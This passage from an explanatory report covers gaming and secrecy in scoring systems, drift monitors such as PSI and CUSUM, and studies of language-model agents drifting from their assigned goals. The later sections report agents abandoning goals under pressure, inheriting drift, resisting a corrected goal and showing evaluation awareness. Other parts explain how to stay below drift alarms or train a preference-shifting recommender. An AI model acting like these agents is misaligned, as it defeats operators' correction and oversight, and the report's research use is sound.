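The lender also has to know how much it costs applicants to fake a point. If a point costs 0.5, applicants will fake up to 20 points, and everyone whose true score is 50 or more will pass a mark of 70. If a point costs 2, they will fake no more than five, and people with true scores from 60 to 64 will lose a loan that they would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, but proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can do this for every kind of cost. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian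 social network, using a rough model of what it costs a spammer to change a message. The approach was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the cost model was wrong and there was little gaming.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average amount that someone who deserves approval would have to spend to get it. In the example, this burden is 0 at a pass mark of 60 and about 1.4 (55 ÷ 40) at a pass mark of 70. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that raises its accuracy by guarding against gaming also raises the social burden.

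The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues analysed 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for a prime-rate loan. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, a higher pass mark widens the gap between what creditworthy black and white borrowers have to spend to reach it. The gap would be wider still if black borrowers paid more for each point, which they think plausible because of differences in wages. Milli and colleagues assumed these costs and did not measure them. They recommend that institutions consider a compromise, such as the pass mark of 65 in the table.

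A lender could also discourage gaming by relying less on measures that people can easily fake, or by using imprecise ones. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which noise in the measurement removes the incentive to game a published rule. If each recorded score is wrong by a random amount of up to 20 points in either direction, faking one point raises an applicant's chance of approval by at most 1 in 40. That increase is worth 0.25 to her, while faking the point costs her 1. Nobody would fake anything, but the noise would make the lender reject someone with a true score of 70 a quarter of the time.

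### When people respond by improving

In the loan example, applicants raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes a different case, in which a borrower learns that lenders look at whether people pay on time and how much they owe relative to their salary. She starts paying her debts on time, and her score rises. Even if she did it only to get a loan, she has probably become a safer borrower. Disclosure helps here because paying on time is part of being a reliable borrower, whereas owning books does not make a child a better student if they go unread.

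Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only when the measure a system uses is loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. People must also be able to change the measure, understand how the change would affect the result, and find it worthwhile, and the result must be a wrong decision. An employer who prefers tall people for stocking shelves can safely disclose this, because a short applicant cannot make herself taller. She can, however, reply that short people may be better at stocking the lower shelves. Fooling a system sometimes even corrects an error, as when job applicants change their names to avoid a bias the system learned from past hiring decisions.

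These conditions rule out most gaming of the clinic's tool. If the hospital takes age, admissions and laboratory values from its own records, the practice can easily fake only the ten points for the diagnosis code. The hospital could prevent this by calculating kidney function from its own blood tests. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers can often choose a measure that is harder to game instead of keeping the existing one secret.

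They also argue that formulas with many inputs are hard to game, because people would have to understand the formula and change several things at once. This argument is more convincing for someone who applies for one loan a year than for a practice that refers 20 patients a month. The practice can try different codes, see who gets a place, and learn what works without understanding the formula.

It can be hard to tell gaming from improvement. In a 2016 post, *You Say You Want Transparency and Interpretability?*, Rayid Ghani describes systems that police departments use to flag officers who may be at risk of harming the public. A department might flag anyone who has used force more than three times in 90 days. Some departments worried that an officer who knew he was close to the limit could be careful for ten days, until earlier incidents no longer counted. Ten days of restraint is good, but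 the officer also avoids a meeting with a supervisor that might have changed his behaviour for longer.

Ghani also worked with school districts on a model that predicted which pupils would fail to graduate on time. Officials did not want teachers to see it, in case they inflated maths grades to lower their pupils' risk scores. He gives no evidence of how often this happened. He advises choosing measures that people can game only by doing the right thing, or that are at least harder to game, such as a pupil's percentile instead of the raw grade. If the school calculated percentiles within each class, a teacher who raised every grade equally would not change any pupil's percentile. But a weak class would then have the same share of high-ranking pupils as a strong one, so the measure might predict late graduation less well.

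The hospital would face the same ambiguity if it published the value of the kidney disease code and the share of one practice's patients with that code then rose from 15 to 30 per cent. The practice might be inventing diagnoses, or it might have started testing for a disease it used to miss. To find out, the hospital could repeat the blood tests for a sample of newly coded patients.

### Why secrecy can make decisions less accurate

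Secrecy works well if people know nothing about the rule and do not try to game it. A lender with a secret pass mark of 60 would then approve exactly the 40 people who will repay. But people often find out part of a rule. Hardt and colleagues warn that information may leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. In Germany, a data donation project collected samples from the public to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula.

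Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention this project and analyse a lender that guards against gaming but also hides its rule. Applicants estimate the rule from what they can observe, such as their friends' results, and respond to that estimate. Ghalme and colleagues define the cost of secrecy as:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the real rule

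Suppose the lender secretly sets its pass mark at 70 and expects people who score 60 to 69 to inflate their scores to reach it. Applicants believe the mark is 68. Those from 58 to 67 inflate their scores to 68, while those at 68 and 69 think they are safe and do nothing. The lender rejects all 12, including ten who would have repaid. It would have made no errors with a published mark of 70, so the "price of opacity" is 10 percentage points. The applicants' estimate would by itself misclassify only two people, those at 68 and 69, but ten people lost loans they deserved because applicants acted on it. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small misunderstandings can lead to larger errors in this way.

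The price can also be negative, as it is when nobody games the secret mark of 60, so the theory does not show that publication is always better. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had less information to estimate the rule from.

Later work considers rules that change and options between full secrecy and full publication. Shao, Xie and Yang's *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that hiding the current rule can backfire when people respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a way to release information gradually so that qualified people learn enough to pass but unqualified people do not learn enough to game the system. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri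 and Rosenfeld (2026) let the system choose its rule and how precisely to describe it, so it can balance accuracy against the burden on users. Much of this theory assumes that people calculate their best response. Milli and colleagues also assume this, but think real people are unlikely to do it.

### Explanations that reveal a model or its data

A hospital that never publishes its formula may still reveal it through explanations. If a printed explanation says that kidney disease added ten points to a patient's score, anyone who reads it learns how much recording that diagnosis raises the score. Each explanation of a more complicated model reveals less, but someone who collects many of them may be able to build an approximate copy of the model and test changes to the inputs on it without the hospital noticing.

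Explanations can also expose the people whose records the developers used. Ghani suggests explaining a prediction by showing similar cases, partly because these are hard to use to game the system. But if the clinic's screen shows a real earlier patient, such as an 83-year-old woman from a small town who has a rare heart condition, a neighbour might recognise her. Choosing this kind of explanation to protect the formula may therefore put patients' privacy at greater risk. The clinic could instead show an invented patient with typical features, but this would describe the data behind the score less exactly.

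### A monitor that can also shift preferences

Some tools for detecting manipulation can also help someone carry it out. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor for software that chooses what content people see online. If such software is trained to maximise long-term engagement, it has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

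The monitor is a model of the users, trained on records of what a recommender showed them and what they chose. It estimates their preferences and simulates how a new recommender would change them before anyone deploys it. Carroll and colleagues compared the simulated preferences with two baselines, the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would develop if they saw random content. They then used each baseline to score the items users chose under the new recommender. A low score means users have come to choose things they would otherwise have valued less.

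Carroll and colleagues also used this user model to train one new recommender to maximise engagement alone and another to score well on engagement and both baselines. The results come from simulated users.

| What the recommender was trained to maximise | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
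| Engagement and both baseline scores | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Both recommenders were trained on the same model of the users. An operator only has to remove two terms from the training objective to get the manipulative version, and engagement rises by 17 per cent. An operator who wanted to promote a particular opinion could instead add a term that rewards moving users towards it.

The monitor was also less accurate for the more harmful recommender, the version trained on engagement alone. It estimated the sum of that version's three scores at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. For the other version it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52. It still ranked the two correctly, which is what someone choosing between them needs most. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they caution that real people's preferences probably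 change in more complex ways.

The clinic would face a similar problem if it recorded physicians' first opinions to detect a sponsor's influence. A vendor with access to this record could learn which physicians are easiest to persuade and which screens persuade them. The clinic should therefore keep the record from the vendor and share only summaries that do not identify physicians or compare screen designs.

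### Operators who intend harm

Disclosure to the organisation that runs a system helps only if that organisation wants to prevent harm. A drug company's marketing department helped design Practice Fusion's opioid alert, so the company understood the alert well. Neither the doctors who saw the alert nor their patients knew about the marketing department's role.

Transparency can help the user of a system harm other people. Suppose a health insurer wants to get rid of expensive customers and buys software that predicts each customer's costs for the coming year. The software states its assumptions, gives faithful explanations and issues warnings when the data it uses change, but only the insurer sees this information. The insurer uses the explanations to decide which illnesses to exclude from next year's policies, and the warnings to keep the predictions accurate.

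Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that lawmakers should expect such conflicts of interest. They regard decision-makers as agents of the public who also have their own interests. A decision-maker who claims to fear gaming, or claims that a formula is a trade secret, may be sincere or may be hiding bias or careless design. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want decision-makers to justify such claims and regulators to be free to reject them.

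They accept that a secret rule is sometimes best, because a measure that people cannot game may be too difficult or expensive to develop. They also think the argument for secrecy is weakest when a system is very inaccurate, since gaming cannot make an already uninformative measure much worse.

### Different information for different audiences

Cofone and Strandburg propose giving each audience the information it can use. Everyone would see a system's error rates, while regulators, auditors or courts could see the code in confidence. The hospital could combine this with an explanation for each patient.

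| Audience | What it receives | What it can check | What a practice that games the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Error rates, overall and for different groups | Whether the tool serves some groups worse than others | Almost nothing |
| The patient and physician | The facts that most affected this patient's score | Whether those facts are correct | Which facts matter |
| The auditor | Code, weights, thresholds, test data and contracts | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and who paid for the tool | Nothing, unless the material leaks |

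Suppose the published figures show that the tool misses 15 per cent of the men who would benefit from the clinic and 35 per cent of the women. Cofone and Strandburg would demand an explanation for such a gap and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, further disclosure. They would do the same if false alarms were much more common than missed cases, or the reverse. The prosecutor's best test would require an explanation under this rule, because all its errors were false alarms. However, a good screening test for a deadly disease might show the same pattern, because missing a case is much worse than a false alarm.

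The public would also overlook some harms. For example, drug advertisements influenced language models but barely changed their error rates. The figures can also be unreliable, because the clinic can only estimate how many of the patients it turned away would have benefited.

A patient who receives an explanation can point out an admission missing from his record. To do this, he needs to know that admissions matter, but not how many points each one adds. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) recommend this kind of partial disclosure, arguing that people will find it hard to game a system if they know which facts it uses but not how it combines them. Partial disclosure would not stop the referring practice from gaming the score, because a diagnosis code takes almost no effort to enter and can only raise the score. The practice will therefore enter the code however many points it adds.

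An auditor can test for a sponsor's hidden instruction and compare the contracts with the weights. The threshold for any drift alarm should be confidential, since someone who knew it could make changes slowly enough to stay below it.

### Captured auditors and leaks

Everyone else has to take the auditor's word for what the confidential material shows. If he depends on the vendor for his next contract, he has a reason to approve a bad tool. A false certificate can be worse than none, because it leads people to trust a tool they would otherwise question. The judge, for example, did worse with a bad test she believed was neutral than with no test.

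Cofone and Strandburg (2026) acknowledge that auditors and other intermediaries bring new conflicts of interest. They advise regulators to look at who funds auditors, and suggest that expert government agencies are best suited to oversee private companies. Others worry that companies would capture such an agency too. Hospitals could pay a second auditor to repeat a random one in five audits. If the second auditor detected a bad tool 80 per cent of the time, each false approval would have a 16 per cent chance of being discovered. A captured auditor who approved ten bad tools would have an 83 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. This works only if the vendors have not also captured the second auditor.

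Confidential material may also leak, which benefits only the people who see it. If one practice learns how heavily the system weights the kidney disease code, its patients take places from equally sick patients at practices that don't know. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) examines how such differences in information affect fairness between groups. After a leak, publishing the weights may be fairer than trying to restore secrecy, though honest practices would still lose places to those that invent diagnoses.

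A hospital should choose a formula that would still work reasonably well if it became public. It can replace a diagnosis code with a blood test before the formula leaks, and change the weights if it does. The hospital cannot undo a leak of patients' records, so auditors should examine them on its own computers and leave without copies.

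## How systems flag drift in inputs and goals

Hospitals can use a drift monitor instead of rechecking every premise of a tool each week, which would take too long. The monitor is a program that compares current conditions with a baseline and raises a flag when the difference exceeds a threshold.

### From a baseline to a flag

Suppose the heart failure clinic wants to know whether its patients have changed. It first chooses a baseline, such as the 2,400 patients referred in the tool's first year. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals define a baseline when they accept a tool and compare later data with that baseline.

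The clinic then decides what to measure. It could track the patients' ages and diagnoses, the scores, the number of missing entries or the patients' later admissions to hospital. This choice can change how accurate a tool appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely used warning tool that scores each patient many times during a hospital stay. It reported the tool's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The tool's AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5 per cent by the first method and about 4 per cent by the second.

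Next, the monitor measures the difference between the baseline and the present as a single number, called a distance, and compares it with the threshold. With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter to patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that users may then see little reason to update or pause a model. The clinic should therefore base its threshold on how large a change would harm patients, as well as how large a change chance could produce.

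### What shows without outcome data

Statisticians call input drift, a change in the mix of cases, "covariate shift." They call a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "concept drift." For example, if a new drug halves emergency admissions among patients with kidney disease, the clinic's patients look the same as before, but the ten points its risk score adds for kidney disease are now too many. A system can also change because somebody updates it or because it begins to pursue a different goal.

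| What changes | Example at the clinic | What the hospital can see without outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More patients are over 80 | The change itself, but not whether the scores have become less accurate |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | A new drug lowers the risk from kidney disease | Usually nothing |
| The system, after an update | The same patient now scores 59 instead of 71 | Changed scores, if it runs old cases through both versions |
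| The goal | The ranking begins to favour short stays | Changed choices, if it knows what the assigned goal requires |

Outcome data arrive late. The clinic's tool predicts emergency admissions within a year, so nobody can fully judge January's scores until the following January. The clinic's treatment also changes the outcomes. If it works, patients with high scores will avoid emergency admissions, and their scores may look like false alarms.

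The radiology societies point out that hospitals cannot calculate error rates in real time, and suggest comparing a tool's findings with the radiologist's final report. This comparison is quick, but it works poorly if the radiologist saw the tool's finding first and deferred to it, because agreement would then stay high while both the tool and the radiologist became less accurate.

### The population stability index

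Lenders often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). They sort people into groups and compare each group's present share with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over all groups of (present share − baseline share) × ln(present share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A group whose share has not changed adds nothing, and any other group adds a positive amount, so a rise in one group cannot cancel out a fall in another. Suppose the clinic's patients have grown older:

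| Age | Baseline share | Present share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022 |
| 70 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Under the usual interpretation, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. The clinic's monitor would therefore not raise an alert, although the share of patients aged 80 and over has risen by half.

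The review also reports that the PSI's critical values, the levels that chance alone would rarely exceed, depend on the number of people and groups, which the customary levels do not account for. When nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the PSI averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of people. For a month's 200 referrals in three age groups, that average is 0.01, and the PSI would exceed 0.03 by chance in only about one month in 20. The clinic's 0.063 is therefore probably a real change. But if the clinic sorted 90 patients into ten equal groups, chance alone would give an average of about 0.1, and the monitor would often flag drift when nothing had changed. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the two populations, so a single patient with a newly introduced code could trigger a flag.

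The PSI does not account for how much the model depends on each input. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its most predictive input was a label for appointments with no reason given. The label applied to 13 to 15 per cent of appointments in the early training years, but only 5 or 6 per cent later. If the hospital treated it as a yes-or-no input, a fall from 14 to 5.5 per cent would give a PSI of about 0.09, just under the warning level. Shifts among the other recorded reasons could add to that. In a 13-month test before staff began to use the model, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation, and the study attributes part of the drop to drift in the inputs.

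### Adding up small differences

The PSI compares two periods and forgets everything between them. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up small differences over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the latest observation and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero and cannot fall below it. Each update subtracts the allowance k, so ordinary variation does not accumulate. The monitor raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds the threshold h.

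Suppose the clinic tracks the average age of each week's referrals in standard deviations, a measure of how much that average usually varies from week to week. The clinic sets k at 0.5 and h at 5.

| Week | Difference from baseline | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 6.1 (alarm) |

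No single week was unusual enough to trigger a Shewhart chart, an older method that tests each observation separately and typically raises an alarm at three standard deviations. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm because patients were older than usual in six of the seven weeks.

Statisticians describe such charts by their average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes these figures for the two methods:

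| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, also gives 465 for these settings. The figures are for a monitor that keeps two totals, one for rises and one for falls. If it kept only the total for rises, false alarms would be about half as frequent.

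The clinic records one observation a week, so an average of 465 observations between false alarms means one about every nine years. The monitor would detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about ten weeks, but it would take an average of 139 weeks, or two years and eight months, to detect a shift a quarter of that size. The system would rank thousands of patients in that time. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could make even smaller changes.

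The clinic can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms. By a standard approximation, lowering h from 5 to 4 would cut the wait for a one-standard-deviation shift from about ten observations to eight, but false alarms would come every 170 observations instead of every 465. In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k at half the shift the designer most wants to detect. A small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones.

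False alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. If the clinic followed 60 inputs, each with its own chart, and they varied independently, it would get a false alarm about every eight weeks. Raising h on every chart would make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of real changes. The clinic would do better to follow only the inputs that can move a patient's score by several points, since a change in the others would do little damage.

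### A fall in performance that the scores did not show

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk that each of more than five million veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died within that time fell from 18.3 per cent in the 2016 data to 14.3 per cent by 2020. The tool wrongly flagged an estimated 18,288 more people than before.

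Most of the decline came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died fell from about 18.4 to 15.7 per cent, and the share among all veterans fell from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent. Yet the scores barely moved, with the same average (3.9 per cent), median and spread in both years. Kolla and colleagues did not run an input monitor, but one that tracked only the scores would have flagged nothing. Counting flagged veterans would not have helped either, because the tool ranks people by percentile and so flags the same share every year.

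A monitor that tracked individual inputs would probably have raised most of its flags a year too late. Nineteen inputs, including hospital admissions and telephone consultations, changed markedly over the whole period, but most of these changes appeared between the 2019 and 2020 scores, after about two thirds of the decline had already happened. Knowing which inputs had changed did not help correct the drift, because retraining the model without them did not reduce it.

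These figures do not show that the tool became worse at ranking people. It had flagged about 47 per cent of the veterans who were later admitted or died in 2018, and 50 per cent in 2019. Fewer veterans had a bad outcome, so a list of fixed length contained more people who did not. This wastes places if a service offers everyone on the list a palliative care visit, but it matters less if the service wants to miss as few people as possible.

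*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues that performance measures alone are unlikely to reveal a change in inputs unless the model performs much better on some classes of cases than on others. For example, if a tool is equally accurate for chest scans from two machines, its accuracy will not change when one machine replaces the other. The change in inputs may still matter later, so the study recommends monitoring both inputs and performance.

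### An alarm that was almost always on

An input monitor can also raise so many flags that they stop being informative. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency patients an Australian hospital would admit, so that managers could plan beds. They trained it on two years of emergency visits, then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

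The PSI for the patient's main complaint exceeded 0.25 in every quarter but one over the six years. By the usual interpretation, the hospital would have had a red flag almost continuously from 2018. But the model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, so managers could not have used the flag to decide when to intervene. For age, the PSI stayed below 0.02, even though the average patient was 1.7 years older by the end.

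The problem did not show in the model's AUROC either, which was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 in the simulation. But the average daily error in predicted beds rose from almost nothing to 7.4, or about 12 per cent of the 62 patients the hospital admitted each day. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them correctly while giving probabilities that are too high or too low. If it doubled every patient's probability of admission, the AUROC would stay the same, but the hospital would prepare twice as many beds as it needed.

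Retraining the model every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining it every three months did no better. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found a similar divergence in existing tools for three conditions. Their AUROCs stayed stable over the years, but the accuracy of some predicted probabilities changed and the rate of alerts rose at one of two hospitals. The clinic could tolerate probabilities that are all too high because it allocates a fixed 40 places by rank, but a hospital that gives a treatment to everyone above a 20 per cent risk could not.

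### Updates that users cannot follow

Retraining corrects drift by changing the system, and the people who use it may not know what has changed. Epic, which sells electronic health records software, released a new version of its sepsis warning model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the old version in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better on every measure at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one.

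But the same score meant different things at different sites. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. The sites had different patients, and each had adjusted the model to its own records. A physician who learned at Emory to ignore scores below 30 would miss many cases if she moved to Michigan and kept the habit.

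Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for a related problem, in which experts cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same case. Suppose the clinic's tool gave a patient 71 points in January and, after an update, gives 59 to a patient with the same record. The update may have corrected an error or introduced one. The newer score is not necessarily more accurate, because a model that is better on average can still be worse for some patients.

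The problem is worst for people who know the old version well, because they have learned when to trust it. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted this knowledge, and people and system together became much less accurate until the users had relearned the system's behaviour. Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned:

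compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right about 80 of 100 patients. The new one is right about 72 of those and 18 of the other 20. Accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 90 per cent. But the new version is wrong about eight patients for whom the physician could rely on the old one, and these are the errors she is least likely to look for.

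One objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and that a model can affect far more decisions at once. The first reply is weaker for a language model, which can also answer such questions, although the experiments with hints showed that its stated reasons may leave out what changed the answer.

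Ordinary explanations describe only the current version, so they do not solve the problem. Hatherley considers explanations that compare two versions, but expects them to be approximations that could make users overconfident. He also considers "update cards", short notes on what has changed, but these describe the model in general and do not explain why a particular patient's score fell. A readable formula avoids much of the difficulty. If the clinic's tool is a weighted sum, the physician can compare the two lists of weights and see, for example, that each admission now adds 6 points instead of 12. That would fully explain a drop from 71 to 59 for a patient with two admissions. She would still need outcome data to judge whether 6 is the better weight.

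In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that telling users about every update would overload them, but telling them nothing would leave them relying on outdated knowledge. They propose disclosing a change when it is large enough to affect how a particular group of users should rely on the system. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only after a substantial modification, which they consider too coarse for this purpose. An update could make a system less reliable for women over 80 without changing its overall accuracy. A physician treating such a patient would need to know at once, though the regulator might not.

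The clinic could do this by keeping 500 old cases and running them through both the current and updated versions before each update. If fewer than 2 per cent of patients cross the cut-off for a place, it might record the change and tell nobody. If the affected patients are mostly newcomers to the city, it should tell the physicians who see them. This test needs no outcome data, but it can reveal only changes that affect the kinds of patients among the 500.

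### Testing whether an agent keeps its goal

Decision-support systems increasingly include language-model agents, which use software tools over many steps to carry out a task. An agent gets its goal from its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start. As it works, it also reads messages, reports and its own earlier output, any of which can draw it away from that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In a baseline run, the agent worked without pressure. In the test run, it received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as complaints from pension funds about low returns. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal. The researchers then compared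 its purchases in the two runs:

goal drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline run − the same share in the test run

If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. The score is zero if the percentage does not fall. Arike and colleagues scored agents' actions because an agent's account of its own goal might be false.

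All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was reducing emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent it had no other goal, reduced drift significantly in every case. In another test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps.

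The agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. For example, almost all the shares Claude 3.5 Haiku bought after the switch were suitable, but it did not sell enough of the unsuitable ones it already held. A monitor that tracked only purchases would have missed this drift.

The agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of equal length, so the length of the task did not explain most of the drift. They drifted more when the record contained many examples of their own meaningless replies, which suggests that they were imitating their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so the evidence for it is limited.

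At the end of the runs, the researchers asked the agents to state their goal. The models that had drifted most also stated the wrong goal most often. Asking an agent its goal may therefore be a useful and easy check, at least when the agent has no reason to conceal the answer.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models mostly pass the original pressure test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents showed no drift over 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

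The result changed when the newer models took over a task from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but often failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version of the test. A hospital that replaced a drifting agent with a better model could therefore still have the drift if it gave the new model the old agent's working record.

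Following instructions well in a direct test did not guarantee resistance to drift. When the system prompt and a user's message gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than every other model except the two from the GPT-5 family, but it still drifted in several of the longer tasks.

Menon and colleagues also tested agents that ordered the queue in an emergency department. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressed them to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of possible errors in the queue:

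goal drift = pairs of patients in the wrong order ÷ pairs that could be in the wrong order

Suppose two insured and two uninsured patients are waiting, which makes four pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient. If the agent puts one uninsured patient first and the other last, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.5.

Most of the newer agents resisted the pressure, and they recovered from inherited drift more often than in the investment task. Menon and colleagues suggest the queue may have been an easier task. But a low drift score here means the agent kept putting insured patients ahead of sicker ones, because the score measures departure from the assigned goal, not harm. Many physicians would prefer the agent that drifted. A hospital that monitors goal drift therefore also has to ask whether the assigned goal was right.

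### The same words with a different meaning

A goal can drift even if nobody changes its wording. Menon and colleagues compared two system prompts that told the agent to maximise profits. Only one said that the agent had to use its entire budget, including money already invested. GPT-5-mini consistently pursued profit with that prompt, but with the other it often left part of the budget in environmentally friendly shares. "Maximise profits" could mean choosing the most profitable new investments or reorganising everything the fund owned, and the agent's record of earlier trades made the first reading easier to adopt. Menon and colleagues cannot tell whether such agents were uncertain about the goal or interpreted it to suit preferences they already had.

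Suppose the clinic tells an agent to "give priority to the patients who will benefit most". In January, the agent ranks patients by how many emergency admissions the clinic could prevent. It then reads months of emails about a bed shortage, and its own replies, and begins to favour patients whose hospital stays the clinic could shorten most. The agent would still describe its goal in the same words, and a monitor comparing each month's prompt with the last would detect no change. A more exact prompt, such as "the fewest emergency admissions within 12 months", leaves less room for reinterpretation, but someone must still decide whether a transfer from another hospital counts as an emergency admission.

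In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to lower emissions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent that sticks to its earlier behaviour may therefore resist corrections as well as distractions.

The clinic can look for a change in how the agent interprets "benefit" by testing its choices. In January, it could write 100 pairs of patients, chosen so that different readings of "benefit" favour different patients, and have physicians record which patient in each pair should come first. Each month, it would give the pairs to a copy of the agent and count the choices that differ from the physicians'. The copy needs the working agent's full record, because a fresh agent would lack the emails. The pairs also must not be recognisable as a test, because an agent that detects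 one might choose differently than it does with real patients. Menon and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in some transcripts.

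## Slow changes that stay below the alarm threshold

A drift monitor can measure everything correctly and still miss a large change, because it only compares the present with a baseline. Suppose spending on implants for the heart failure clinic's patients starts at $100,000 a month and grows by 1 per cent every month. The monitor raises an alarm when spending is more than 5 per cent above the baseline.

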